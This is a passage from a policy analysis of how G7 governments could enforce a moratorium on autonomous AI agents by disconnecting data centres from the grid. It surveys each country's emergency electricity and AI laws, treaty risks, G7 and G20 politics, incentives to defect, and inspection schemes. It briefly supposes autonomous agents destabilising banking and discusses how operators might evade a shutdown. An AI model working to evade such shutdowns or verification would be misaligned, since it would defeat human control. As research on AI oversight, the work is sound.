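German electricity law allows a network operator to refuse a connection that is impossible or unreasonable for technical, operational or economic reasons. Transmission operators can also reduce a customer's supply when the system is in danger. The strongest power comes from the Energy Security Act of 1975, which lets the federal government regulate how companies distribute and use electricity if the energy supply is in immediate danger and market measures aren't enough. The federal network regulator then acts as national load dispatcher and can give orders to utilities and consumers. Regulations that last more than six months need the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states. The Act also provides for compensation when an order amounts to expropriation.

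These arrangements contain nearly everything a moratorium would need except the right purpose. They apply only when vital energy needs are at risk.

The French government can control and allocate energy supplies by decree in a shortage. The Energy Code also lets the energy minister take temporary safeguard measures during a serious energy-market crisis, or when networks or people's safety are threatened. A court would probably limit the safety condition to dangers that come from the energy system, since the rest of the provision concerns energy, although the wording alone could cover a dangerous AI system.

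In May 2024 the French prime minister blocked TikTok in New Caledonia during deadly riots. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled in April 2025 that the government could interrupt such a service in exceptional circumstances even without a specific statute, but only for as long as it needed to put less drastic measures in place. It annulled the prime minister's order because the order set no time limit and was not conditional on a lack of alternatives. Under that reasoning, an emergency disconnection of a data centre might be lawful for a few days, but a moratorium of several months would not be.

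In Italy, the transmission operator Terna has a plan for rotating disconnections when electricity is short. The government can also issue a decree-law in cases of extraordinary necessity and urgency. The decree takes effect at once and lapses unless parliament converts it into ordinary law within 60 days. This is the fastest way to create a new legal power in any of the three countries, although the decree would have to comply with EU law.

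Italy has also restricted an AI service without using the grid. In March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT there, and restored it about four weeks later after making changes. The authority acted under EU data protection law, which has no rule about autonomy. Officials could use the same law against some covered agents, because an agent that reads customers' invoices, for example, processes personal data.

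### United Kingdom

British electricity distributors must connect a customer on request unless circumstances beyond their control prevent it, the connection would break safety rules, or connecting the customer would be unreasonable in all the circumstances. A distributor might cite a government policy on AI as one of those circumstances, but it would be taking a legal risk on the government's behalf.

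Ministers have stronger powers in a crisis. Section 96 of the Electricity Act 1989 allows them to direct electricity companies to protect electrical installations or reduce the effects of a civil emergency. The section limits civil emergencies to those likely to disrupt electricity supplies. The Energy Act 1976 lets ministers control the supply and use of electricity once the government has declared an actual or threatened emergency affecting fuel or electricity supplies.

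The UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 covers events that threaten serious damage to human welfare, including by disrupting communications or supplies of money, food or energy, so ministers can use it even when the electricity supply is not at risk. It lets them make regulations with almost the force of an act of Parliament. These regulations can prohibit activities and requisition property, with or without compensation. If autonomous agents were bringing down the banking system, ministers could probably use the Act to have the data centres running them disconnected.

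A precautionary moratorium would fit much less well. The emergency must have happened, be under way or be about to happen. The regulations must be proportionate and urgently needed because existing law is inadequate. They lapse after seven days unless both houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case. Ministers could make new ones, but they would struggle to claim urgency for a suspension planned months ahead, because Parliament would have time to pass an ordinary law. No government has used this part of the Act.

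The United Kingdom has no general AI statute. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would regulate data centres with at least one megawatt of computing capacity, or ten megawatts if they serve only their owner. It would also let ministers direct the companies it covers when a cyber threat endangers national security. That approach would suit a moratorium better than section 96, because ministers could direct the site's owner, who controls both the generators and the computers.

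### Canada

Canada's constitution gives the provinces control over electricity generation within their borders, and provinces also regulate local distribution and the terms of supply. Many of their utilities are publicly owned. The federal government could still make covered deployments an offence. In *R. v. Hydro-Québec* (1997), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld federal controls on toxic substances as criminal law, and Parliament might regulate dangerous agents on the same basis. But the federal government would need Ontario's help to have the Ontario building disconnected.

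Among G7 courts, Canada's have most directly considered whether a government may refuse electricity because of what a customer's computers do. On 21 December 2022, the cabinet of British Columbia suspended the public utility's duty to supply new cryptocurrency mines. The suspension included projects already waiting for a connection, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *BC Supreme Court upholds temporary freeze on cryptocurrency interconnections*. Provincial law normally requires utilities to supply customers without discrimination or undue delay, but it also lets the cabinet give directions to the utilities commission.

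Conifex Timber, a forest products company that planned to build cryptocurrency mines, argued that the cabinet had exceeded its powers. The provincial Supreme Court ruled against the company in February 2024, and the Court of Appeal for British Columbia did the same on 3 March 2025 in *Conifex Timber Inc. v. British Columbia (Lieutenant Governor in Council)* (2025). According to Canadian Lawyer's *Conifex Timber Inc. v. British Columbia (Lieutenant Governor in Council)*, the company argued that the cabinet had unduly discriminated between customers based on how they use electricity, and disputed whether the cabinet could act without a commission hearing. The court asked whether the cabinet's decision was reasonable, a standard that leaves the government considerable room. It accepted that economic concerns and the cost of supplying the mines justified treating them differently.

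The court also decided the appeal after the original suspension had ended. The Prince George Citizen's *Conifex loses bid to overturn NDP pause on powering cryptocurrency mines* quotes the court's finding that the dispute could still affect the company's pending requests for service. A company with a covered data centre might therefore be able to continue its case after a short moratorium ended.

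*Conifex* concerned mines that did not yet exist. Blake's *Electricity supply for cryptocurrency mining* describes a later case from Newfoundland and Labrador about a mine that was already operating. The provincial government had exempted its utility from supplying cryptocurrency mines, except with surplus electricity. The company that ran the mine wanted firm supply, but forecasts showed no firm surplus. The court dismissed the company's arguments about procedural fairness and the meaning of the exemption order.

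Together, the two rulings suggest that a Canadian province can refuse firm supply to a category of computing, even at an existing site. They are the best legal precedent for grid enforcement in any G7 country. They do not settle whether a province could refuse supply for reasons of AI safety, because both governments were short of electricity, or expected to be, and wanted to keep it for other customers. A province that cut power to AI agents while it had electricity to spare would need a different justification, and probably a statute that stated it.

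British Columbia has since started to distinguish AI from other computing. In October 2025 it announced a permanent ban on new connections for cryptocurrency mining and a competition for power, with 300 megawatts available to AI and 100 megawatts to other data centres every two years. Ontario introduced a bill in June 2025 that would require government approval before new data centres connect. Both provinces' measures ration electricity for economic reasons and apply only to new sites, so neither would affect the invoice agent in the existing Ontario building.

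Another possibility for Canada's federal government is the Emergencies Act of 1988, which allows temporary national measures when an urgent and critical situation exceeds the provinces' capacity and no other law can deal with it. Depending on the type of emergency, a declaration lasts from 30 to 120 days unless the government renews it, and people who suffer losses can claim compensation. Courts check whether the Act's conditions are met, and in January 2024 the Federal Court ruled that the government's use of the Act against the 2022 trucker protests had been unreasonable.

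Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have been a better tool for regulating AI. It would have let a minister order a company to stop using a high-impact system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. The bill died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025.

### Japan

Article 34-2 of Japan's Electricity Business Act lets the economy minister order customers to limit their electricity use if a shortage threatens the economy, daily life or the public interest. The order can cap customers' maximum demand or total energy use, set times when they must stop using electricity, or restrict what they use it for. This authority is unusually direct because the order binds the customer, so the utility doesn't have to open a breaker.

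The government used an earlier version of this power in summer 2011, after the March earthquake and tsunami disabled many power stations. From July, customers in eastern and north-eastern Japan with contracts of at least 500 kilowatts had to keep their demand 15 per cent below the previous summer's peak between 9 am and 8 pm on weekdays. A deliberate violation could bring a fine of up to ¥1 million. The ministry relaxed the limit for users such as hospitals, railways and some data centres, and ended the restrictions early in September.

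Those rules would have allowed a 100-megawatt data centre to use 85 megawatts during 55 of the week's 168 hours and its full supply the rest of the time. It would have lost at most about 5 per cent of its weekly energy. An operator could have made that cut without stopping any agents.

The precedent is still useful because Japan enforced a limit on large customers across two regions through a legal duty, the customers' own meter records and a modest fine. Article 34-2 also allows the minister to distinguish between uses of electricity, which most shortage laws do not. An amendment adding AI safety as a purpose could therefore be short. It would also have to cover power that customers generate themselves, since the present order concerns electricity from suppliers.

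Japan's government has comparatively little legal power over AI. The AI Promotion Act of 2025 lets it investigate harmful uses and give guidance, but includes no penalties and no power to ban a system. The constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use, so a long shutdown would raise the same question of cost as in Europe.

### Trade and investment treaties

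Trade law would probably not prevent a moratorium that treated domestic and foreign companies alike. The World Trade Organization's agreement on services has exceptions for public order, human life and health, and essential security interests. A moratorium would be harder to defend if a government disconnected foreign-owned data centres but let domestic ones run the same agents.

Investment treaties can cost a government more, because some let a foreign company claim damages before an international tribunal. The Swedish utility Vattenfall brought such a claim over Germany's nuclear phase-out, under the Energy Charter Treaty, and dropped it as part of the 2021 settlement. Italy had already left the treaty in 2016, and Germany, France and the United Kingdom have left since the settlement. The treaty protects existing energy investments for 20 years after a country leaves. Few data centres would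 qualify as energy investments, but a Gulf investment fund that owned a European site might be able to claim under another treaty. A government would be less likely to lose such a claim if the moratorium had a fixed end date, treated companies equally and gave them a fair hearing.

### What new statutes would need

A new statute would have to name AI safety as a ground for limiting electricity supply, so that officials would not have to falsely claim a shortage. It would also define which deployments it covers, require the records of human approval that auditors need, and name the official who may issue an order. That official should be the one responsible for AI, so that the utility or energy regulator would only have to decide how to carry out the order safely.

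The order should also bind the site's owner and give inspectors the right to enter the site and lock its backup power supply. The same law would have to cover on-site power plants, even if they never connect to the grid.

To survive in court, the statute should require officials to go to the AI provider, the cloud company and the owner before the utility, unless delay would be dangerous. It should guarantee a quick hearing, protect hospitals and other essential users, and end each order after a set time, perhaps 90 days, unless officials justify a renewal. Utilities would need protection from liability and a way to recover their fixed costs.

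Compensation is the most expensive choice. At $10 million to $12 million per megawatt a year, a 100-megawatt site would lose $500 million to $600 million in revenue over six months. A government could reasonably refuse to pay a company that had ignored a lawful order, since the company could have avoided the disconnection, but it would have a much weaker case for refusing to pay lawful customers who shared the building.

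Each country would add these provisions to a different set of existing powers.

| Country | Existing power over electricity | Existing power over AI | Main gap | What a new statute would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | DOE orders in a supply emergency; state control of retail service | Export-control letters; orders against foreign transactions | No power over domestic agents; authority split between federal and state governments | Federal duties that bind utilities and site owners directly and override state law |
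| Germany | National load dispatcher in an energy crisis | AI Act; data protection law | Energy must be at risk | An EU ban on covered deployments, then a new purpose in national energy law |
| France | Allocation by decree in a shortage; temporary safeguard measures | AI Act; data protection law | Uncertain authority outside an energy crisis, and only for short periods | The same EU ban, with national rules on time limits and alternatives |
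| Italy | Rotating disconnections in a shortage | AI Act; data protection law | No power to disconnect for AI safety | The same EU ban; a decree-law could start national enforcement |
| United Kingdom | Directions in an electricity emergency; general emergency regulations | No general AI statute | Emergency regulations last 30 days and require urgency | An ordinary act covering data-centre owners and utilities |
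| Canada | Provincial control of supply, including by type of computing | No general AI statute; possible federal criminal law | The federal government can't direct most utilities | A federal ban and matching provincial laws on disconnection |
| Japan | Orders limiting customers' use in a shortage | Investigation and guidance without penalties | No binding power to ban a system | A ban with penalties, and AI safety as a new purpose in Article 34-2 |

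## Whether the G7 would agree and hold together

Premise 6 requires the G7 governments to act together. Seven new statutes would achieve little if one government repealed its own or quietly left its data centres running. As of early December 2026, the members are far from agreeing to a moratorium, and their promises about AI and electricity run counter to one.

### What the G7 has agreed

The G7's main promise about electricity is to give AI data centres access to secure, reliable and affordable power. Energy ministers made it in the *Energy and AI Work Plan* (2025), which Australia, South Korea and Ukraine also endorsed. The ministers also promised to share methods for adjusting data centres' demand, which could help engineers in the seven countries plan curtailment. But they wanted flexible demand so that grids could cope with more data centres, and their measures for reporting energy use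 are voluntary.

The leaders went no further at the Évian summit in June 2026. *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance* (Kirton, 2026) counts 182 commitments in nine joint statements, including 35 on critical minerals and 25 on drug smuggling. None of the statements is mainly about AI. The leaders did agree to share data and develop common standards for evaluating AI models (Bitter, *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, 2026). They also asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability and jobs (techpartner.news, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, 2026).

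The allies wanted more access to advanced AI. The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to the most capable American models. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* explains that members could use the models to strengthen their cyber defences against rivals such as China. The leaders did not agree on a joint declaration, according to DPA's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* (2026). Even the French president, who called for international regulation in the closing *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron* (2026), said that "we all want computing capabilities and data centres".

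When the G7's digital ministers met in October, their chair listed four existing G7 groups for coordinating on frontier AI. 春夏冬 reported that these groups deal with digital policy, cybersecurity, financial supervision and foreign affairs. None deals with energy, so a moratorium enforced through the grid would need another channel. The ministers also rely on the Hiroshima AI Process, in which developers report how they follow an international code of conduct. The number of organisations reporting rose from 19 in April 2025 to 31 in October 2026, but reporting is voluntary, so a government can't use it to enforce a ban.

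### How the June order affected trust

The US order that led Anthropic to take two models offline worldwide came three days before the Évian summit. Bitter writes that the sudden shutdown exposed how much the other G7 members depend on the United States. According to Euronews' *AI takes centre stage at G7* (2026), the shutdown confirmed European fears of an American "kill switch" and strengthened the case for technological sovereignty. Macron welcomed American recognition that frontier models could be dangerous but criticised the response as strictly nationalist, SecurityWeek reported. German chancellor Friedrich Merz said Europe needed to catch up on technology (Rose, *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs*, 2026).

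The order showed that the United States is willing to stop an advanced model and can do so within hours, which a moratorium would require. But the United States acted alone, and its order singled out foreigners. Allies would now have good reason to ask whether an American-led moratorium would apply equally to American companies and who would decide when it ended.

The other G7 members also have more reason to build their own data centres and models. According to Bitter, members are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on programmes to reduce their dependence on the United States. If these programmes succeed, a future moratorium will need the cooperation of more governments that stand to lose from it.

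### Where governments stand in late 2026

Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that a White House official said on 1 September that Washington would press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. The next day, the G20's *Innovation Ministerial Statement* (2026) called on members to "develop their own policies and preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technologies. IANS (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said all 20 countries had agreed to it. The ministers also endorsed the G20's *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), which ask governments to consider the opportunity cost of delaying a technology's adoption.

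Lutnick had issued the order against Anthropic less than three months earlier. The American government is therefore willing to suspend an AI model when it sees a danger, but it doesn't want an international body to make that decision.

The G20 leaders will meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (Ceballos, 2026). Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Under the compact, people would be able to tell when an AI system was going wrong and step in. Developers would disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts would check their work, and governments would keep AI out of the hands of bad actors. Stepping in could include a shutdown, but Burnham did not propose suspending a class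 of deployments. His government will seek this agreement before introducing a domestic AI law, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026).

Before the September meeting, Canada signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety, Stan reported. Canada and France were the only G7 members among the first six governments to sign the Paris declaration on AI safety on 9 November. The text published by the Prime Minister of Canada lists growing autonomy and loss of control as risks and includes a promise by the signatories to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations. Those results could help governments decide which agents to suspend.

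The EU already has binding rules in its AI Act. But European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said at Évian that Europe and the United States should speed up the use of advanced AI in industry and healthcare while keeping the most powerful models safe, according to DPA.

Campaigners, including those calling for a global moratorium on frontier AI, want more than any of these governments has offered. In September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must not cross. That deadline is less than a month away, and they have reached no such agreement.

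### Why a member might defect

A serious accident could change these positions, but each government would still be tempted to let the others bear the cost. Suppose, for simplicity, that the seven members are the same size. Each member that suspends covered agents loses 5 units of business a month, but makes all seven members safer, a benefit worth 2 units a month to each. A member that refuses while the other six comply also attracts work they have banned, worth 3 units a month.

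| Situation | Calculation | Monthly result for this member |
|---|---|---|
| All seven suspend covered agents | 7 × 2 − 5 | 9 |
| The other six suspend, and this member hosts their work | 6 × 2 + 3 | 15 |
| Only this member suspends | 2 − 5 | −3 |
| Nobody suspends | 0 | 0 |

All seven countries would be better off with a moratorium than without one, but each would do even better by staying out while the others complied. A penalty of more than 6 units a month would remove that incentive.

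The other members could also threaten to restart their own agents if they discovered a defection, which would leave everyone with nothing. If discovery takes three months, a defector gains 15 units a month, or 45 in total, before the moratorium collapses. Complying for a full year yields 9 units a month, or 108 in total, so the threat deters defection at first. With four months left, however, complying yields only 36 units, less than the 45 from defecting. If inspectors could discover a defection within one month, a member would gain by defecting only in the last month.

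A fixed end date would discourage owners from building replacement data centres abroad, but it would also weaken the threat of retaliation against members that break the agreement as the date approaches. Governments could reduce this problem by agreeing on penalties that continue after the moratorium ends, such as a temporary loss of access to advanced chips.

### American and Chinese participation

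The real members are far from equal in compute. On the shares assumed earlier, the United States has 72 of the G7's 78 percentage points of world AI compute. If the other six suspended covered agents and the United States did not, the moratorium would apply to about 8 per cent of the group's compute, and American data centres could easily absorb the displaced work. If only the United States suspended them, the moratorium would apply to about 92 per cent.

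The losses would be just as uneven. In the example, the seven members lose a total of 35 units a month. If each member's loss is proportional to its share of compute, the United States loses about 32 units and each of the others less than half a unit. A full moratorium is worth 14 units to each member, so the United States ends up about 18 units worse off and each of the others more than 13 units better off.

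The result changes if the benefits follow population. The United States has about 44 per cent of the G7's people, so it would receive about 43 of the 98 units of benefit, for a net gain of 11. Its decision would therefore depend mainly on how much danger it believed its own people faced. Allies could offer to share the cost, but their participation would add little to American safety.

American officials would also worry about China, which has about 10 per cent of world compute. If China stayed out of the moratorium, its companies could take G7 customers from American ones. This is probably the strongest American argument against the moratorium. Banning G7 customers from using covered agents would reduce that risk, but governments couldn't enforce the ban through the grid.

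If China joined, the moratorium would cover about 88 per cent of the world's compute. An agreement between only the United States and China would cover about 82 per cent, more than one among the whole G7. China could also enforce a moratorium through the grid, since its provinces have already had power companies cut off Bitcoin miners. But each country would want stronger proof of compliance from a rival than from an ally.

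The G7 is a poor place to negotiate such an agreement. Bitter notes that the G7's AI framework excludes China, though members can include China in their discussions when they want to, as Macron said they did in a video conference on economic imbalances on 11 June. A meeting between the American and Chinese presidents might be more promising. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reports that sources expected the Miami summit to be the setting for one, but that does not mean either president wants to discuss a moratorium.

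### The test of the oil price cap

The G7 has tried to enforce a restriction through services its members dominated. In June 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the leaders agreed to explore a cap on the price of Russian oil. The cap on crude took effect on 5 December, with the EU and Australia taking part. Companies in the participating countries could ship, insure or finance Russian crude for buyers elsewhere only if the buyers paid $60 a barrel or less. The governments wanted to keep Russian oil on the market while reducing Russia's income from it.

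Their power came largely from insurance. A group of mutual insurers, mostly in Europe, covers about 90 per cent of the world's ocean-going ships by tonnage. But an insurer rarely knows what a cargo sold for, so the rules let it rely on a signed statement from its customer. A moratorium would have a similar weakness if officials did not check operators' declarations about their agents.

The cap seemed to work at first. Russia's main export crude averaged about $49 a barrel in January 2023, more than $30 below Brent, the international benchmark. The Russian government's oil and gas revenue fell by 24 per cent that year. It is hard to say how much of this the cap caused, because the EU's ban on importing most Russian crude by sea began on the same day, and world oil prices were also falling.

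The effect then faded. The same crude averaged about $83 in September 2023, well above the cap, and Russia's oil and gas revenue rose by 26 per cent in 2024. Russia had come to rely on a "shadow fleet" of mostly old tankers with obscure owners and insurance from outside the coalition. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that Russia had spent about $10 billion on this fleet, and that by June 2024 the fleet carried almost 90 per cent of Russia's seaborne crude exports.

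Governments were slow to respond. The United States did not sanction tanker owners for breaking the cap until October 2023, ten months after it began. Governments later blacklisted individual ships, and the EU had listed almost 600 by the end of 2025. In June 2026, Macron said that French and British authorities had each recently boarded a shadow-fleet vessel. The coalition also split over the price when the EU and Britain lowered their cap to $47.60 a barrel in September 2025 and the United States did not.

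An AI moratorium would probably also be most effective in its first months, before other countries could add capacity to take on the displaced work. To keep it effective, governments would need to have inspectors and a procedure for listing evaders in place on the first day, rather than ten months later.

The comparison is too optimistic in two respects. The cap was meant to reduce Russia's revenue, whereas a moratorium would reduce the revenue of the members' own companies, which would lobby to end it. Insurance gave the G7 influence over ships anywhere in the world, but G7 utilities can disconnect only data centres at home. Advanced chips and cloud services are a closer match for insurance, because companies in G7 countries supply them to customers abroad.

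Russia could evade oil sanctions by buying old tankers from many sellers, but almost all advanced AI chips come from a few factories in Taiwan. Assembling data centres to evade a moratorium would therefore take longer, at least for services with millions of users.

### What the Financial Action Task Force did differently

The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) at its 1989 summit in Paris to combat money laundering. The FATF's recommendations are not a treaty, and it can't fine a country. It gained much of its influence by publishing the names of countries with weak controls. In 2000 and 2001 it blacklisted 23 countries and territories, and by 2006 it had removed them all as they improved their laws and supervision.

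Private businesses do much of the enforcement. When FATF lists a country, banks elsewhere look more closely at transactions with it, which makes them slower and more expensive. Kida and Paetzold estimated in a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper that being on FATF's "grey list", its milder category, reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. The United Arab Emirates, a likely host for AI work that left the G7, spent two years on the grey list and got off it in 2024 after tightening its controls.

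The G7 could publish a similar list of countries that host banned agents for customers in the G7. Chip sellers, cloud companies and lenders would have to run extra checks before doing business in those countries. Unlike the oil price cap, the list would let other governments regain full access by changing their rules. It would work best against countries such as the Emirates, whose plans for large data centres depend on American chips.

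FATF is too slow to be a complete model. It existed for more than a decade before it blacklisted any country, and evaluating one country can take 18 months, longer than a temporary moratorium might last. It has also had little success in forcing the United States, its most powerful member, to comply. In 2016 FATF gave the United States its lowest rating for identifying the real owners of companies. Congress passed a law to fix this in 2021, but in 2025 the Treasury exempted domestic companies from it. FATF has never put the United States on either list.

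### What members would need to verify

Governments could read each other's laws, but they would also want evidence that the agents had stopped.

| What members need to know | Possible evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Where the large sites are | Connection records, satellite images, chip sales | Small sites and chips that have moved |
| Whether a dedicated hall is off | Meter readings, fuel deliveries, visits | A utility meter does not record on-site generation |
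| Whether agents have stopped at a shared site | Provider logs and customers' approval records | The records contain confidential data |
| Whether government agencies have stopped their agents | Inspections by other members | Military and intelligence secrecy |

The last row could cause the worst disputes. Every member would probably exempt some military and intelligence work, and none would let foreign inspectors examine it freely. A government could then protect a favoured company by classifying the company's agents as defence work. Members could limit this by agreeing to cap exempt computing and requiring it to run at separate, declared sites. Inspectors could check the size and power use of these sites without seeing what the computers did.

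For commercial sites, inspectors from the host country could read the confidential records while observers from other members chose which sites to visit. Suppose the G7 has 400 large sites and operators are cheating at 5 per cent of them. If observers choose 60 sites at random, and inspectors always recognise cheating, the chance of finding at least one case is more than 95 per cent. If only one site is in breach, the chance is 60 ÷ 400, or 15 per cent. Random visits could therefore expose a government that tolerated widespread evasion, but would probably miss a single secret project.

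Somebody would have to organise these visits. Gizmodo reported that the Red Lines campaigners want an independent body and "robust, auditable verification mechanisms". However, the American position in the G20 leaves little room for a new institution. The Paris declaration suggests working through an existing network of government bodies that evaluate AI. The network's members know how to test models, but they would have to learn how to inspect a data centre and its generators.

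### How members could respond to a defector

The United States has the most influence over a country outside the moratorium that hosts banned agents. It could refuse to license new chips for that country and order American cloud companies to stop hosting the agents in their data centres there. It could also offer access to its best models, under a "trusted partners" scheme, only to countries that join the moratorium. The same measures would work against a smaller G7 member. They would have much less effect on China, which already faces American chip controls and has its own AI companies.

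If a member defected, the others might retaliate by reconnecting all their own data centres at once, but that would end the moratorium. They could instead let each member restart a small amount of covered work until the defector complied. The agreement should set that amount beforehand, because governments would find it hard to negotiate while companies were demanding their power back.

The allies would have few ways to punish the United States. They could ban American agents from their own markets, and the EU could fine companies that broke such a ban. American providers would lose some customers, but the data centres in Ohio and Virginia would keep running. Each ally would then have to decide whether to keep its own sites disconnected while about 92 per cent of the G7's compute was free to run agents.
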